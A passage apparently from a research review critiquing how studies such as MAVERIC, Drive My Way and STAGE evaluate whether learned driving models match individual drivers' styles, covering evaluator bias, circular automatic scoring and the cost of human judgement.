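*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch with a learned driver. The researchers trained a network on 30 people's driving, then had 24 new people drive in a moving simulator. Each new participant rode with four versions of the learned driver: one that imitated their own driving, one that was more aggressive, one that was more cautious, and one that differed in other respects. Participants rated the aggressive version as more aggressive than the imitation (p = 0.017) and the cautious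 one as less aggressive (p = 0.002). They could thus recognise the styles, but more than 20% liked the aggressive version best and more than 25% the cautious one. No participant compared their own version with one made for someone else.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tested whether a model's driving resembled that of a particular person. Thirty people drove 20 simulated scenarios, and the model learned to imitate 25 of the drivers, using a questionnaire about each driver as input. Ten evaluators compared recordings of a driver with runs by the model and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. For two drivers from the training data, the average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3, compared with 5.1 and 6.2 for an older method. For two of the five drivers not used in training, they were 7.8 and 8.0, compared with 3.9 and 3.5.

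These ratings don't show whether the evaluators would have found a run made for a different driver just as similar. If a run made for a cautious driver also scored 8 against an aggressive driver's recordings, the rating would be weak evidence of a match in personal style. The paper does not report whether the evaluators knew which method produced each run, and they were not asked which driving they would choose.

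An automatic check can partly test whether a policy reflects a driver's preferences. Wang and colleagues sorted the drivers into clusters and tested whether each run fell into its own driver's cluster. It did on 83% to 92% of test routes for these four drivers, compared with 25% to 58% for the older method. Because each cluster represents a type of driver, the check can't establish that a policy matches an individual's preferences.

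In a second study, five evaluators scored how well clips matched an instruction to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively. The new model's scores ranged from 7.2 to 9.3 out of 10. A baseline scored 6.0 to 7.6, even though its average speed hardly changed between aggressive and conservative instructions (7.7 and 7.2 metres per second). The criteria also included comfort and safety, so good driving could raise a clip's score even if it didn't match the instruction.

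Another problem is that the evaluators' own tastes probably influenced what they reported as a match. For all three systems, in all four types of scenario, two evaluators gave their highest scores to conservative driving, two to aggressive driving and one to neutral driving. A crossed test would measure those tastes, which averaging over evaluators conceals.

### What automatic scores miss, and what people cost

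Automatic tests can be circular. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model with an adjustable aggressiveness setting. A module learned to score aggressiveness with the Bradley–Terry loss, from pairs that a program had labelled using rules about speed, throttle, distance to other cars and position in the lane. To test whether the model could match a human driver, the researchers scored the human's driving with this module, gave the model those scores as settings, and scored the model's driving with the same module. The scores agreed closely, but no person judged whether the driving felt equally aggressive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one setting may seem more aggressive to a driver in some road scenarios than in others. Their test cannot detect this error because the same module scores both drives.

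Even measures that seem obvious can be wrong. Schrum and colleagues found no significant link between the closest following distance and their learned measure of aggressiveness, although people often associate following closely with aggression. They suspect they found no link because drivers could change lanes at any time. Some participants in Basu and colleagues' study judged the cars by features the researchers had not measured.

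Human judgement takes time and money. Schrum and colleagues paid each of their 12 participants from the general public $250. Three laps of the Circuit de la Sarthe take about 14 minutes, so one person would need about nine hours to compare 20 pairs of whole races. Comparing 50-second excerpts instead would take just over half an hour, but the aggressive agents attempted only about four overtakes per race, so at least three quarters of such excerpts would show none. Researchers could select excerpts in which another car is nearby, using the same rule for every agent.

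Because people cannot watch every agent in all 552 cars, the practical way to compare many training runs and find crashes or incomplete laps is to use automatic measures, such as a program that counts collisions in every race. A crossed test needs only a sample of those runs, and half an hour per judge adds little to the work of training a dozen agents on 15 PlayStations.
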